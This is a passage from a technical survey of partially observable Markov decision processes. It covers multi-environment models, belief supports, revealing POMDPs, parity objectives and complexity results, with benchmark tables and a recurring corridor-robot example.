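Some models have few belief supports, so the exact algorithm can solve them without dividing them into parts, even when they have many states.

### A secret that never changes

In a multi-environment Markov decision process, the agent always sees its state but does not know which of $k$ known environments it is in. Each environment has its own transition probabilities, and the agent stays in the same one forever. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced the model with the example of a medical treatment that has to work for two populations of patients, when doctors can't tell which population a patient belongs to. Other examples are guessing a password and crossing a floor with a hole in an unknown place. Badings and colleagues point out that the model is also called "hidden-model MDP" and "POMDP-lite", among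 other names.

The agent's belief support consists of the state it sees and the set $J$ of environments that are still possible. When action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, only the environments that allow this move remain:

$$J' = \{\, j \in J : P_j(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \,\}.$$

With $n$ states and $k$ environments, there are at most $n(2^k-1)$ supports, a bound that grows linearly with $n$ when $k$ is fixed. For 1,000 states and five environments, the bound is 31,000. The same model written as an ordinary POMDP has 5,000 hidden states, one for each pair of a state and an environment, and the general bound is $2^{5000}-1$.

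Suppose the corridor robot always sees its cell, but its motor may be wired backwards, so that "left" takes it right and vice versa. The two possible wirings are the two environments. Each of the five cells can be paired with either environment or with both, so there are 15 supports. If the robot doesn't know the wiring, it has no safe move in cell 1 or cell 3. In cell 2 both moves are safe, and the robot learns the wiring once it changes cell. If the wheels spin and it stays in cell 2, it learns nothing and tries again. The winning region therefore contains seven supports: cell 2 with both wirings possible, and cells 1 to 3 with each known wiring.

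Van der Vegt and colleagues treat this model as a special case of a POMDP, but Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues object in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) that a POMDP cannot express a worst-case choice of environment. Randomising can also help the agent in this model, though it is never necessary in a POMDP. If the robot is in cell 1 and doesn't know the wiring, a coin toss gives it an even chance of surviving the next move under either wiring, while any fixed move is certain to be fatal under one of them. The disagreement doesn't affect probability-one guarantees, because a policy is safe with probability 1 in every environment exactly when it is safe with probability 1 in a POMDP that picks the environment at random and gives each one a positive chance.

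### Solving one set of candidates at a time

The set $J$ can only shrink, so it changes at most $k-1$ times during a run. In a general POMDP, by contrast, a support can shrink and grow again. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this difference in a recursive algorithm for reaching a goal with probability 1. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, with two co-authors, extends the method to safety and several other objectives. For safety, the algorithm finds the winning states for a candidate set $J$ as follows:

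1. List the moves that would rule out at least one environment. Each of them leads to some state $s'$ with a smaller set $J'$.
2. Run the algorithm on each pair $(s', J')$ and record only whether it is winning.
3. Count the losing pairs as forbidden and the winning ones as safe exits. Then solve the rest of the problem, in which $J$ stays the same and the agent sees everything that changes.

When the robot with the unknown wiring moves left from cell 2, it reaches cell 1 if the wiring is normal or cell 3 if the wiring is reversed. The recursive calls show that both outcomes are winning, so cell 2 is winning too.

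Each call works on a smaller set than the one before, so at most $k$ calls are open at once. Each needs only a polynomial amount of memory, and so does the whole algorithm. The price is time, because the algorithm forgets its intermediate results and has to compute them again. Suilen and co-authors bound the running time by $(n^2|A|)^k$ times a polynomial, and describe the bound as conservative. With 100 states, four actions and ten environments, the first factor is about $10^{46}$. The deletion algorithm would have to store 102,300 supports for the same model and check about $n^2|A|2^k$ transitions, or 41 million. A designer with few environments should therefore simply list the supports. The recursion matters mainly for theory, where it places the problem in a lower complexity class than the general one:

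| Question | General POMDPs | Any number of environments | Fixed number of environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe forever with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Reach a goal with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Meet a parity objective with probability 1 | undecidable | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Meet a parity objective limit-surely | undecidable | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
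| Approximate the best worst-case probability of meeting a parity objective | undecidable | doubly exponential space | NP-hard even for two |

Raskin and Sankur proved the polynomial-time results for two environments. Suilen and co-authors extended the first three results to any fixed number of environments, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended the fourth.

The limit-sure question becomes decidable because the environment never changes, so the agent can repeat an experiment until it has good statistics. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with two card games. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, and it must eventually name the missing card. Each new card it sees rules out one environment, so it can wait until it has seen all 51, which takes about 230 looks on average, and then answer with certainty.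 In the second, the deck has an extra copy of one card, which the agent must name. It can choose the card it has seen most often, and its chance of being right approaches 1 the longer it waits. But no sequence of cards rules out any of the 52 possibilities, so it can never answer without risk.

Knowing the state does not lower the complexity class for expected reward over a limited number of steps. Suilen and co-authors recall that the problem is PSPACE-complete with multiple environments, as it is for POMDPs in general. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show that it remains PSPACE-complete if the agent knows neither its state nor its environment and must do well in the worst environment.

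### Why many environments are hard

The problem stays PSPACE-hard when the number of environments can grow, because the secret clause in the 1987 proof never changes during a run and so can serve as the environment. In van der Vegt and colleagues' version of the proof, the process ends in success as soon as a variable's value makes the secret clause true. An agent that is still playing knows that the secret clause is not yet true, so $J$ is the list of unsatisfied clauses. The agent must empty this list by the time it runs out of variables.

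Every run of this process ends in success or failure, so reaching the goal with probability 1 is the same as avoiding failure with probability 1. The proof therefore also applies to safety. A formula with 40 variables and 100 clauses gives a process with only 122 visible states, but the bound on the number of supports is $122 \times (2^{100}-1)$, or about $10^{32}$.

A safe policy can also need a lot of memory. Another construction by van der Vegt and colleagues has $2r$ environments in $r$ pairs. The agent first receives one clue per pair, which rules out one environment in that pair. It then has $r$ guesses, just enough to try every remaining environment. Any combination of clues is possible, so the agent must be able to distinguish $2^r$ combinations, or about a million with 40 environments. The recursive algorithm can establish that a winning policy exists, but writing the policy down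 would take more than polynomial memory.

The number of environments can also make a problem look harder than it is. Van der Vegt and colleagues note that RockSample is a multi-environment model, since the rover sees its position and the rocks' quality is fixed. With nine rocks, each good or bad, there are 512 environments and up to $2^{512}-1$ candidate sets. However, each reading concerns a single rock, so each rock is known to be good, known to be bad or still uncertain, which leaves only $3^9 = 19{,}683$ sets.

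### Holes, cars and secret codes

For practical use, van der Vegt and colleagues built a prototype called PaGE, which explores only part of the graph of supports. It solves that part once treating everything unexplored as winning, which shows what is certainly losing, and once treating it as losing, which shows what is certainly winning. PaGE explores further until it can classify the starting point as winning or losing. To save work, it also uses the fact that a state that is winning for one set of environments is winning for every nonempty subset.

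The experiments compared the prototype with two general POMDP methods. One constructs the graph of beliefs, and the other is the SAT-based search for growing winning regions. In Grid, a robot crosses a floor with a hidden hole and senses danger from one cell away. In Frogger, a car starts in an unknown place. In Pacman, a ghost responds to the agent's moves by an unknown rule, and in Catchman, the agent has to catch the ghost. Mastermind is a simplified version of the code-breaking game, and Clues is the construction with $r$ clues and $r$ guesses. PaGE explores large candidate sets first by default, but it can also explore small ones first. The limits were 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory.

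| Benchmark | Environments | States | PaGE, large sets first | PaGE, small sets first | Belief graph | SAT-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 39 | 152 | 1.6 s | 0.4 s | 12.6 s | 121 s |
| Grid | 199 | 474 | out of memory | 6.4 s | out of memory | out of time |
| Frogger | 99 | 4,000 | 6.1 s | 5.9 s | out of time | out of time |
| Pacman | 256 | 4,096 | 21 s | 27 s | 204 s | out of time |
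| Catchman | 256 | 14,641 | 65 s | 83 s | 16 s | out of time |
| Mastermind | 81 | 31 | 128 s | 654 s | 250 s | out of time |
| Clues | 20 | 43 | 198 s | 131 s | 218 s | out of time |
| Clues | 24 | 51 | out of memory | out of time | out of memory | out of time |

PaGE was usually the fastest, though not in Catchman. Neither the number of states nor the number of environments predicts the difficulty well. PaGE took six seconds to solve a Grid model with 199 environments and a bound of about $10^{62}$ supports, but it failed on a Clues model with 24 environments and a bound below a billion. In Clues, a huge number of candidate sets can actually arise, and the agent has to distinguish them. The order of exploration can also matter a lot, since the default order failed on the larger Grid model.

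PaGE can also prove that no policy exists, which the SAT-based search cannot do. In a version of Frogger with a car so wide that the agent can't get across, PaGE proved this for 15 environments in 0.2 seconds, while the belief-graph method took 744 seconds.

### Predictable moves from an uncertain start

In a deterministic POMDP, each action has exactly one outcome in each state, and the agent is uncertain only about where it started. Each possible starting state therefore leads to a single current state after any given sequence of actions. Observations can only rule out starting states, so the belief support never grows.

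Brice and colleagues handle an unknown start by keeping a separate belief for each possibility and marking it as eliminated when an observation contradicts it. If moves are deterministic, each of these beliefs is a single state. With $k$ possible starts, the agent's knowledge is then a list of $k$ entries, each of which is one of $n$ states or the mark "eliminated". At least one entry must remain, so there are at most

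$$(n+1)^k - 1$$

supports. For 1,000 states and two starts, the bound is 1,002,000. The order of the entries doesn't matter for safety, so one can also count the sets of one or two states directly, which gives 500,500.

This bound is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed number of starts $k$, but $k$ is now the exponent. In a multi-environment model each environment is either possible or not, whereas here each possible start also has a hidden position. Loops with prime lengths show that many of these combinations can occur. Suppose a robot starts at the beginning of one of three loops, of lengths 2, 3 and 5, and moves forward one state at each step without seeing anything. With ten states and three starts, the bound is 1,330, and 30 supports arise. With ten loops, as in the earlier process, billions arise.

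If the number of possible starting states can grow with the model, the problem is at least NP-hard even for a short horizon. The 1987 process for an agent without observations is an example, because the hidden choice of a clause can be treated as the starting state and everything after that is deterministic.

The structure is easy to lose, though, because wheels that sometimes spin are enough to make the support grow.

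### Sensors that report late

Suppose a sensor identifies the state exactly, but its readings arrive $d$ steps late. The agent knows where it was $d$ steps ago and which actions it has taken since. These two things determine the support, so once readings have started to arrive there are at most

$$n\,|A|^d$$

supports. Before that, the agent knows only the starting support and its own actions, which adds fewer than $|A|^d$ supports if there are at least two actions.

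A robot with 100 positions, four actions and a sensor delay of three steps has at most 6,400 supports after the first reading. Each state of a POMDP for this robot must record the last four positions so that the sensor can report them later, which gives up to $100^4 = 10^8$ states. The model can therefore have far fewer supports than states. But the bound on supports grows exponentially with the delay, reaching about $10^{14}$ at 20 steps.

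A short delay can also decide whether a safe policy exists. Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 2, its wheels may spin, and at each step it learns where it was before its latest move. After a first move left, it may be in cell 1 or 2, so it goes right. It then learns which cell it was in before that second move. If it was in cell 1, it is now in cell 1 or 2, and if it was in cell 2, it is now in cell 2 or 3. It can go right in the first case and left in the second, and continue like this forever without having to consider all three cells possible at once.

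With a delay of two steps, the robot has no safe policy. Its first reading arrives after two moves and only confirms that it started in cell 2, so at that point it has no more information than the robot without a sensor. The exact algorithm can establish immediately that no safe policy exists, because there are at most 20 supports once readings arrive, but only a faster sensor would help the robot.

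### Histories that reveal the state

In some models the agent can always work out the exact state from its recent actions and observations, even though no single observation is enough. Every support then contains a single state, so there are at most $n$ supports.

Suppose the corridor robot knows that it starts in cell 2 and can feel whether its wheels have spun. It never sees its position, but it can count the moves that worked, so it always knows its cell and can turn back before reaching a pit. A designer doesn't need to list any supports to check whether an agent will always know its state. An agent that knows its starting state will always know its current state if and only if, from every state it can reach, each action and the resulting observation leave only one possible next state.

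Sometimes the agent needs a few steps to find out its state. Consider a vehicle with 100 possible positions and nine possible speeds, and a camera that shows only the position. At each step the speed changes, partly by chance, and the vehicle then moves by an amount equal to its new speed. After the first picture, all nine speeds may be possible, so the next move must be safe for all of them. From the second picture on, the difference between the last two positions gives the current speed. There are at most 100 supports after the first picture and 900 after the second, compared with a general bound of $2^{900}-1$. Safety from the second picture on is a fully observed problem, which an ordinary graph search can solve in polynomial time.

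### Decodable models

In the decodable models of Dobson and colleagues, observations identify the state often but not always. Formally, a POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if at each step some decoder $D$, which may guess at random, satisfies

$$\sum_{z} O(z \mid s)\, D(s \mid z) \;\geq\; \rho \qquad \text{for every state } s.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the guess is right when the true state is $s$. Solving a linear programme gives the best decoder and the largest possible $\rho$ in polynomial time.

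Dobson and colleagues' planning algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward. It relies on long runs of wrong guesses being unlikely. If $\rho = 0.9$, for example, the decoder is wrong six times in a row with probability at most $10^{-6}$. The algorithm can therefore ignore most of the older history, although it cannot determine with certainty which of the recent guesses was right.

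This gives no probability-one guarantee, because the planner can ignore unlikely runs. Suppose that falling into a pit has reward $-1$, all other rewards are 0, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The algorithm may then return a policy with a one in a thousand risk of falling into the pit, even if a policy with no risk exists.

A high $\rho$ doesn't imply that a safe policy exists, either. Suppose the corridor robot has a sensor that reports the correct cell with probability 0.9 and each of the other two cells between the pits with probability 0.05. The model is 0.9-decodable, but every reading is possible in each of the three cells, so no reading rules out a cell. The supports are therefore the same as without a sensor, and if the wheels can spin, there is no safe policy.

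Conversely, an agent can be certain of its state even when $\rho$ is low. For the robot that feels its wheels spin, the state has to record both the current cell and whether the last move worked. Each of the robot's two readings then fits three states, so no decoder that uses only the latest reading can achieve more than $\rho = \tfrac13$. The robot still always knows where it is, because it can count the moves that worked.

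Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko studied models in which each observation is possible in at most $m$ states, for a small number $m$. This assumption helps with both expected reward and safety. A decoder that picks one of these states at random is right with probability at least $1/m$, as Dobson and colleagues note, so their algorithm applies. The support after any observation must be a nonempty subset of these states, so there are at most $|Z|(2^m-1)$ supports after the first observation. In a building with 500 pairs of identical rooms, a robot that sees only what its room looks like has at most 1,500 supports, and the exact algorithm can examine all of them.

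## Sensors that sometimes reveal the exact state

Some sensors report a robot's exact position only occasionally, for example when a satellite signal gets through. If, at any step, the reading might fail to arrive, such a sensor doesn't help guarantee safety with probability one, because the robot must also be safe on runs where no reading arrives. Occasional readings matter more for long-run objectives, where an agent that tracks only its belief support can misjudge what it can achieve.

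### Objectives about the long run

Suppose a robot must visit its charger infinitely often and enter a narrow corridor only finitely often. No finite part of a run determines whether the robot succeeds, because it can always return to the charger after a long absence or stop entering the corridor later.

A parity objective expresses such requirements by giving each state a number. Here the corridor gets 3, the charger 2 and every other place 1, and the robot succeeds if the highest number that it meets infinitely often is even. If it keeps returning to the corridor, that number is 3. If it eventually stays out of the corridor but keeps visiting the charger, the number is 2, and if it gives up both, the number is 1. (The earlier definition used the smallest number instead of the highest. One can convert either form into the other by renumbering the states.)

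A simpler requirement uses only the numbers 0, 1 and 2. If 1 marks a bad event and 2 a good one, bad events may keep happening forever only if good events do too.

### Where belief supports go wrong

As with safety, and for the same reason, whether a policy satisfies a parity objective with probability 1 depends only on the support of the starting belief. But later in the run, the agent may need to remember more than the support of its current belief.

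*Revelations* gives a two-state counterexample, which we can picture as a hidden fuse. The fuse starts intact, blows at each step with probability, say, ½, and then stays blown. The agent cannot observe or affect the fuse, so from the first step on, the support of its belief is always {intact, blown}.

To solve the problem on supports alone, one has to give each support a number. The natural choices are the highest and the lowest number among its states. The fuse ends up blown forever with probability 1, so the true result depends only on the number for "blown":

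| Intact | Blown | True result | Using the highest number | Using the lowest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | failure | success (wrong) | failure |
| 1 | 0 | success | failure (wrong) | success |
| 0 | 1 | failure | failure | success (wrong) |
| 1 | 2 | success | success | failure (wrong) |

*Revelations* works through the first case and notes that other numbers produce the remaining errors. Each choice can give a false "success", which makes it unsound, and a false "failure", which makes it incomplete.

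In the first row, the support always contains a state in which the fuse is intact. But the probability that the fuse is intact halves at every step, so with probability 1 it is intact at only finitely many steps.

The exact algorithm for reaching a goal avoids this error by checking every state in each support and deleting the support if any state has no path to the goal. Here, no path leads from a blown fuse to an intact one. The same method works for visiting a set of states infinitely often, but not for visiting a set only finitely often, because the answer can then depend on whether infinitely many small risks have a finite sum.

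### Weakly and strongly revealing models

*Revelations* looks for models in which reasoning with supports gives the right answer. It defines a revelation as a history after which the support contains a single state, so the agent knows exactly which state it is in.

- A POMDP is **weakly revealing** if, under every policy, infinitely many revelations occur with probability 1.
- A POMDP is **strongly revealing** if every possible transition can also come with a signal that identifies the new state.

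If observations depend only on the new state, as in the notation used so far, the second condition means that every state $s'$ that the agent can enter has an observation $z$ with

$$O(z \mid s') > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad O(z \mid s'') = 0 \text{ for every } s'' \neq s'.$$

Every strongly revealing model is weakly revealing. A system that keeps resetting at random to a known state, with a signal at each reset, is weakly revealing even if the agent learns nothing between resets. *Revelations* conjectures that revelations are common in practice but leaves the question to future work.

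One can check the strong condition in polynomial time by going through the transitions. Checking the weak condition is EXPTIME-complete because that condition covers every policy and all the supports that can arise.

Strongly and weakly revealing models can also differ greatly in how long the agent waits for a revelation. In a strongly revealing model, every step has at least a fixed positive chance of a revelation. *Revelations* constructs a weakly revealing model with $n+2$ states in which the first revelation takes at least $2^n-1$ steps. The support works like a binary counter. The right signal lowers the count by one, some wrong signals reset it to the maximum, and the agent knows its state only when the count reaches zero. With 32 states, the first revelation takes over a billion steps even if every signal is the right one.

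### Why revelations help

Suppose an agent chooses its actions based only on its support. Each time it learns that it is in state $q$, it has the same knowledge and the same plan as before, so each event has the same probability of happening next. If the agent learns infinitely often that it is in $q$, then with probability 1 every event that has a positive probability of happening next also happens infinitely often.

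So if a support keeps recurring, the agent visits each state in it infinitely often, and the highest number in the support is the right one to use. This can fail without revelations, as in the fuse example, where the chance of finding the fuse intact shrinks instead of returning to its old value.

This argument proves that a "success" is correct in every weakly revealing model. For the numbers 0, 1 and 2, *Revelations* proves that a "failure" is also correct. Suppose an agent with a winning policy learns infinitely often that it is in state $q$. If the agent can avoid every 1 from $q$ with probability 1, it can do so by tracking supports. If it can't, the gap between safe and unsafe gives every policy at least a fixed positive chance of meeting a 1 after each such visit. The agent then meets 1 infinitely often, so it must also meet 2 infinitely often to succeed. In that case, a policy based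 on supports can keep returning to a support that contains a 2.

An algorithm can therefore answer the question by working on the graph of supports, and the question is EXPTIME-complete.

### A robot that waits for a gate

The objective with the charger and the corridor uses the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and with these numbers a "failure" can be wrong even in a weakly revealing model. *Revelations* gives an example that can be pictured as a robot waiting at its base for a gate to open, though it cannot see the gate. The gate opens with probability ½ at each step. If the robot sets off when the gate is open, it reaches the charger; otherwise it has to go through the corridor. Either way, it then returns to base and the gate closes. An announced reset may also close the gate and return the robot to base at any moment during the wait.

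The model is weakly revealing because the robot is back at base infinitely often and knows it. Only three supports arise:

| Support | Highest number |
|---|---|
| base | 1 |
| waiting, with the gate open or shut | 1 |
| charger or corridor | 3 |

The robot can succeed, although all the numbers are odd and success therefore looks impossible from the supports. It does so by waiting longer in every round, like the agent in the repeated version of the wait-and-commit process. In round $n$ it sets off once $n$ steps have passed without a reset. By then the gate is still shut with probability $2^{-n}$, so with probability 1 the robot uses the corridor only finitely often and visits the charger infinitely often. As in that process, no policy with finite memory succeeds.

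*Revelations* turns this example into a proof of undecidability by replacing the gate with an arbitrary process that the robot controls but cannot observe. The robot can meet the objective with probability 1 exactly when it can bring the hidden process to a target state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Deciding whether it can do the latter is the limit-sure problem for an agent with no observations, and that problem is undecidable.

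A strongly revealing version of the gate would sometimes send a signal that identifies it as open. The robot could wait for that signal before setting off, so it would never have to use the corridor. It could choose its actions from supports alone, without a counter. *Revelations* proves that supports are enough for every parity objective in strongly revealing models, where deciding whether an agent can succeed with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete.

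*Revelations* proves that strong revelations do not guarantee decidability when another player also chooses actions. In such games, it is undecidable whether the first player can ensure, with probability 1, that the play visits a set of states only finitely often.

### The tiger problem with an occasional certain answer

In the original tiger problem, the only policy that is safe with probability 1 listens forever. *Revelations* changes the problem so that each sound is a correct hint with probability 0.80, a wrong hint with probability 0.15, and a definite answer with probability 0.05. An agent can wait for a definite answer and then open the right door without risk. The answer takes 20 sounds on average and arrives within 100 with probability above 99%.

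*Revelations* compares the exact algorithm on this problem with three learning algorithms, A2C, DQN and PPO, which received the current support as an input. Over 500 simulations of 500 steps each, the experiment measured how long bad events went without a later good event to make up for them. None of the learning algorithms matched the exact algorithm.

This is weak evidence against learning in general. The model has four states, and the learners trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings. They earned 100 for a good event and lost 1 for a bad one, so they had little reason to wait for certainty. Once one side has three more hints than the other, the tiger is on that side with probability above 99%.

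### Using imaginary revelations to rule out a policy

Revealing models are also useful when the real sensor never reveals the exact state. *Revelations* suggests adding imaginary signals to any POMDP so that each transition has a small chance of revealing the new state. The new model is strongly revealing, so an algorithm can decide whether any policy meets the objective in it, even when that question is undecidable for the original. An agent can always ignore extra information, so if no policy meets the objective in the new model, none does in the original.

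A simpler test assumes that the agent sees every state, which leaves a problem solvable in polynomial time. But this test can find a policy that fails when the agent doesn't see every state. Suppose an agent must choose between two buttons right after its first move, and a hidden state determines which button is correct. An agent that sees every state succeeds, but one with only a small chance of a revelation may have to guess. *Revelations* therefore recommends running the polynomial-time test first, and the exponential-time test only if the first finds a policy.

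Neither test can prove that a policy exists in the original model. In the tiger problem, for example, the version with definite answers has a policy that opens the right door with probability 1, but the original has no such policy.

### When success can be made as likely as desired

A year after *Revelations*, *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studied what an agent can achieve when certainty is impossible. The paper defines a model as revealing if, on every visit to a state, the agent has a positive chance of receiving a signal that identifies that state. This condition is the same as strongly revealing.

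The definition requires observations that vary between visits to the same state. If each state had one fixed observation, that observation would have to identify the state, so a revealing model would be fully observed. Elsewhere in the theory, one can assume fixed observations without loss of generality.

For parity objectives in revealing models, they prove that some policy attains the best possible probability of success. So if policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy succeeds with probability 1. The limit-sure and almost-sure questions therefore have the same answer, and both are EXPTIME-complete. This answer depends only on which transitions and signals are possible, whereas the limit-sure answer in the earlier example with a left and a right room changed with the exact transition probabilities.

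| Question | General POMDPs | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with numbers 0, 1 and 2, with probability 1 | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity with numbers 1, 2 and 3, with probability 1 | undecidable | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach a goal limit-surely | undecidable | undecidable | in EXPTIME |
| Meet any parity objective limit-surely | undecidable | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

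An algorithm can also approximate the best probability of success in exponential time. It first finds the states from which an agent that knows its state can succeed with probability 1. The best probability of success equals the best probability that the agent ever learns it is in one of these states.

The next step limits how far ahead the algorithm has to look. An action is "reliable" if it does not lower the agent's best achievable probability. Let $\delta$ be the smallest positive probability in a model with $n$ states and $|A|$ actions. An agent that picks reliable actions at random learns within $n+2$ steps that it has reached a target, or a state from which no target is reachable, with probability at least

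$$q = \delta^2 \left(\frac{\delta}{|A|}\right)^{n}.$$

It therefore has an answer after finitely many such blocks, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The algorithm uses this number of blocks as its horizon and computes values backwards from there, on a grid of beliefs fine enough to control the rounding errors.

These bounds are very loose. For the tiger problem with definite answers, $n=4$, $|A|=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, so $q$ is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The formula then gives a horizon of about 140 billion steps to keep the error below 0.01, although 90 sounds are enough. Asadi and colleagues (2025) leave practical tests to future work.

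### Decidable but still expensive

A later paper, *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026), considers the average reward per step over an unlimited future. No algorithm can approximate the best achievable average for POMDPs in general, but an exponential-time algorithm can do so for revealing POMDPs, where the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

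The algorithm uses revelations to separate short-term from long-term effects. Suppose the agent can keep moving among a group of supports forever. Once it learns its exact state from a revelation, it can steer towards any other state that can be revealed in the group. This takes only finitely many steps on average, so the best long-run average is the same throughout the group. The remaining problem is choosing which group to aim for, a reachability problem that the 2025 method can approximate.

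The proof that the problem is hard starts from probability-one safety in an ordinary POMDP. The new model differs from the original in these respects:

1. The agent earns 1 at each step in a safe state and 0 in a forbidden state, which it can never leave.
2. Each original transition remains possible, with its original signal.
3. A second version of each transition leads to the same state but reveals it.
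4. A further transition sends the agent back to the start and announces the reset.

If the original problem has a safe policy, the agent can follow it, ignore the revelations and restart it after every reset. The agent then earns a reward of 1 at every step.

Suppose instead that no safe policy exists. By the gap between safe and unsafe, there are $p > 0$ and $N$ such that every policy fails within $N$ steps with probability at least $p$. Let the original version, the revealing version and the reset each occur with probability ⅓ in the new model. The original version then occurs $N$ times in a row with probability $3^{-N}$, and during those steps the agent has only its original information. So after each reset, the agent fails before the next one with probability at least $p \cdot 3^{-N}$. Resets continue until it fails, so it eventually fails with probability 1, and its long-run average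 is 0.

An algorithm that estimates the average to within 0.49 can distinguish 1 from 0, so it can decide probability-one safety. *Revelations* uses a similar construction to prove that parity objectives are hard in strongly revealing models. Both constructions add signals that can reveal the state to the agent, but every support of the original model can still arise when no revelation comes. Revelation makes these long-run problems decidable, but the number of supports can still be exponential.

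Suppose the corridor robot's wheels may spin and a beacon reports the robot's exact cell with probability 0.01 at each step. The beacon makes the model strongly revealing, but while it sends no report the supports are the same as without a sensor, so there is still no safe policy.

The long-run average can also be a poor guide to what an agent will experience. In the version of the ten-loop process without an escape action, the lowest achievable risk had nearly two billion zeros after the decimal point, so an agent could earn the full reward at every step for longer than any machine will run. Its long-run average would still be 0, because resets would eventually make failure certain.

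Asadi and colleagues (2026) argue that revealing models arise naturally when sensors sometimes fail to report. If each state variable has its own sensor, which reports either the exact value or nothing, and the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that all of them report at once and reveal the state. With ten sensors that each work 90% of the time, this happens at about 35% of steps. The argument does not cover sensors that may report a wrong value.

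A designer could use the algorithm to decide whether better sensors are worth their price by comparing the best average reward achievable with each set of sensors. The approximation must be fine enough, because two estimates that are each accurate only to within 0.05 cannot establish a gain of 0.05.

### Certifying part of a temporal-logic objective

If a model has no revelations, a designer can still look for beliefs from which success is certain. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, do this for objectives in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "always eventually return to the charger". They translate the requirement into an automaton that follows the run, then combine the automaton with the POMDP. To meet the requirement, the agent must visit particular states of the combined model infinitely often.

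Each winning support in the combined model has a policy that succeeds with probability 1 from every state in it. If the agent's belief assigns probability 0.7 to those states, that policy succeeds with probability at least 0.7. Zhou and colleagues use such lower bounds as rewards for a modified version of the POMCP planner. When the planner reaches a belief with a certified policy, the agent can adopt that policy or continue searching for a better one.

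The example shows why rewards based on individual states can mislead a planner. States $s_0$ and $s_3$ are both good if the agent can see which one it is in, but $s_0$ requires action $c$, which leads from $s_3$ to a dead end. The agent can safely confuse $s_2$ and $s_5$ because the same action works in both. Rewarding all four states equally does not steer the planner toward this safer pair.

For the same reason, one can't add the probabilities of different winning supports. A corridor robot that is in cell 1 with probability 0.6 and in cell 3 with probability 0.4 can be sure of surviving with probability 0.6, not 1.

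Zhou and colleagues also prune the construction of the rewards to reduce computation. Leaving out a winning support does not affect soundness, since it can only make the lower bound smaller. They report that the method handles a variety of tasks on three standard benchmarks and finds reliable policies where existing solvers fail. However, the certificate requires the exact support, which POMCP's sample of states may not provide.

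Even without pruning, the winning supports must miss some cases in which success with probability 1 is possible, because finding them is decidable, while deciding whether an agent can meet an arbitrary temporal-logic objective with probability 1 is undecidable. The robot at the gate is one such case. Its counting policy succeeds with probability 1, but the method would find no winning support for it. To meet "only finitely often" in the combined model, the robot has to declare at some point that it will never use the corridor again. It can never declare this with certainty, because its risk shrinks from round to round but never reaches 0.

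## Noisy perception, where no guarantee may exist

Unlike sensors that report either the exact state or nothing, many real sensors can mislead an agent, including cameras whose images a neural network has to interpret. If every reading is possible in every state, however unlikely, no reading rules out any state. The agent can then guarantee its safety only with a plan that would also be safe without sensors. In many models no such plan exists, so a faster algorithm would not make a guarantee possible.

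### Readings that rule nothing out

The support update keeps a state $s'$ if the agent can reach it and if it can produce the observation $z$. Suppose that $O(z \mid s') > 0$ for every observation and every state. The second condition then always holds, and the update becomes

$$B' = \{\, s' \in S : P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

The observation has dropped out, so the support depends only on where the agent may have started and what it has done since. (The agent may still notice when it enters a forbidden state, but by then it has failed.)

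Now suppose that some deterministic policy is safe with probability 1, and consider the runs on which the sensor gives the same reading at every step. On these runs the policy plays a fixed list of actions. Any finite path of states that this list can produce has a positive probability of occurring together with those readings. If one of these paths led to a forbidden state, the policy would have some chance of failing. The list is therefore safe from every possible starting state. Since a fixed list of actions is itself a policy, a safe policy exists exactly when some fixed list is safe.

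The proof needs only one reading that is possible everywhere, such as "no signal" from a satellite receiver. But when a signal arrives, the agent learns its position and may be able to guarantee its safety from then on. If every reading is possible everywhere, no reading can reveal the agent's position, so the agent never gains a guarantee this way.

Some models have a safe sequence of actions. For example, the corridor robot that starts in cell 2 with reliable wheels can stay safe by alternating left and right, whatever its sensor shows. Searching for a safe sequence takes only polynomial memory, as it does for an agent without observations.

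### The corridor with a faulty sensor

Suppose the robot's wheels are reliable and it is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3. Before its first move, a sensor reports one of these two cells and is right 99% of the time. If the robot follows the sensor, it goes right after "cell 1" and left after "cell 3", and it falls into a pit exactly when the report is wrong. Otherwise it reaches cell 2 and can safely alternate between left and right moves from then on, so its total risk is 1%.

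After either report, both cells remain possible, and each move is fatal from one of them. The less likely cell has probability 0.01, so the best move has a 1% risk, and no policy has a lower one.

A better sensor reduces the risk but never to 0. If the robot could take several readings before moving, two that agreed would reduce the risk to about 0.01%, and three to about one in a million. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If dirt on the lens causes them, all three readings may be wrong together, and the risk stays at 1%.

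A designer who models the sensor as perfect would miss the risk. In that model, the report "cell 1" leaves only cell 1 in the support, so a shield permits moving right. The computed risk is 0, but the real robot still falls into a pit in one run out of a hundred.

If the wheels may also spin, the lowest achievable risk of falling over an unlimited time rises from 1% to 100%, even if the robot gets a new reading at every step. This is because no support is winning, just as when the robot has no sensor. A more accurate sensor delays the fall but doesn't prevent it.

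### From test images to intervals

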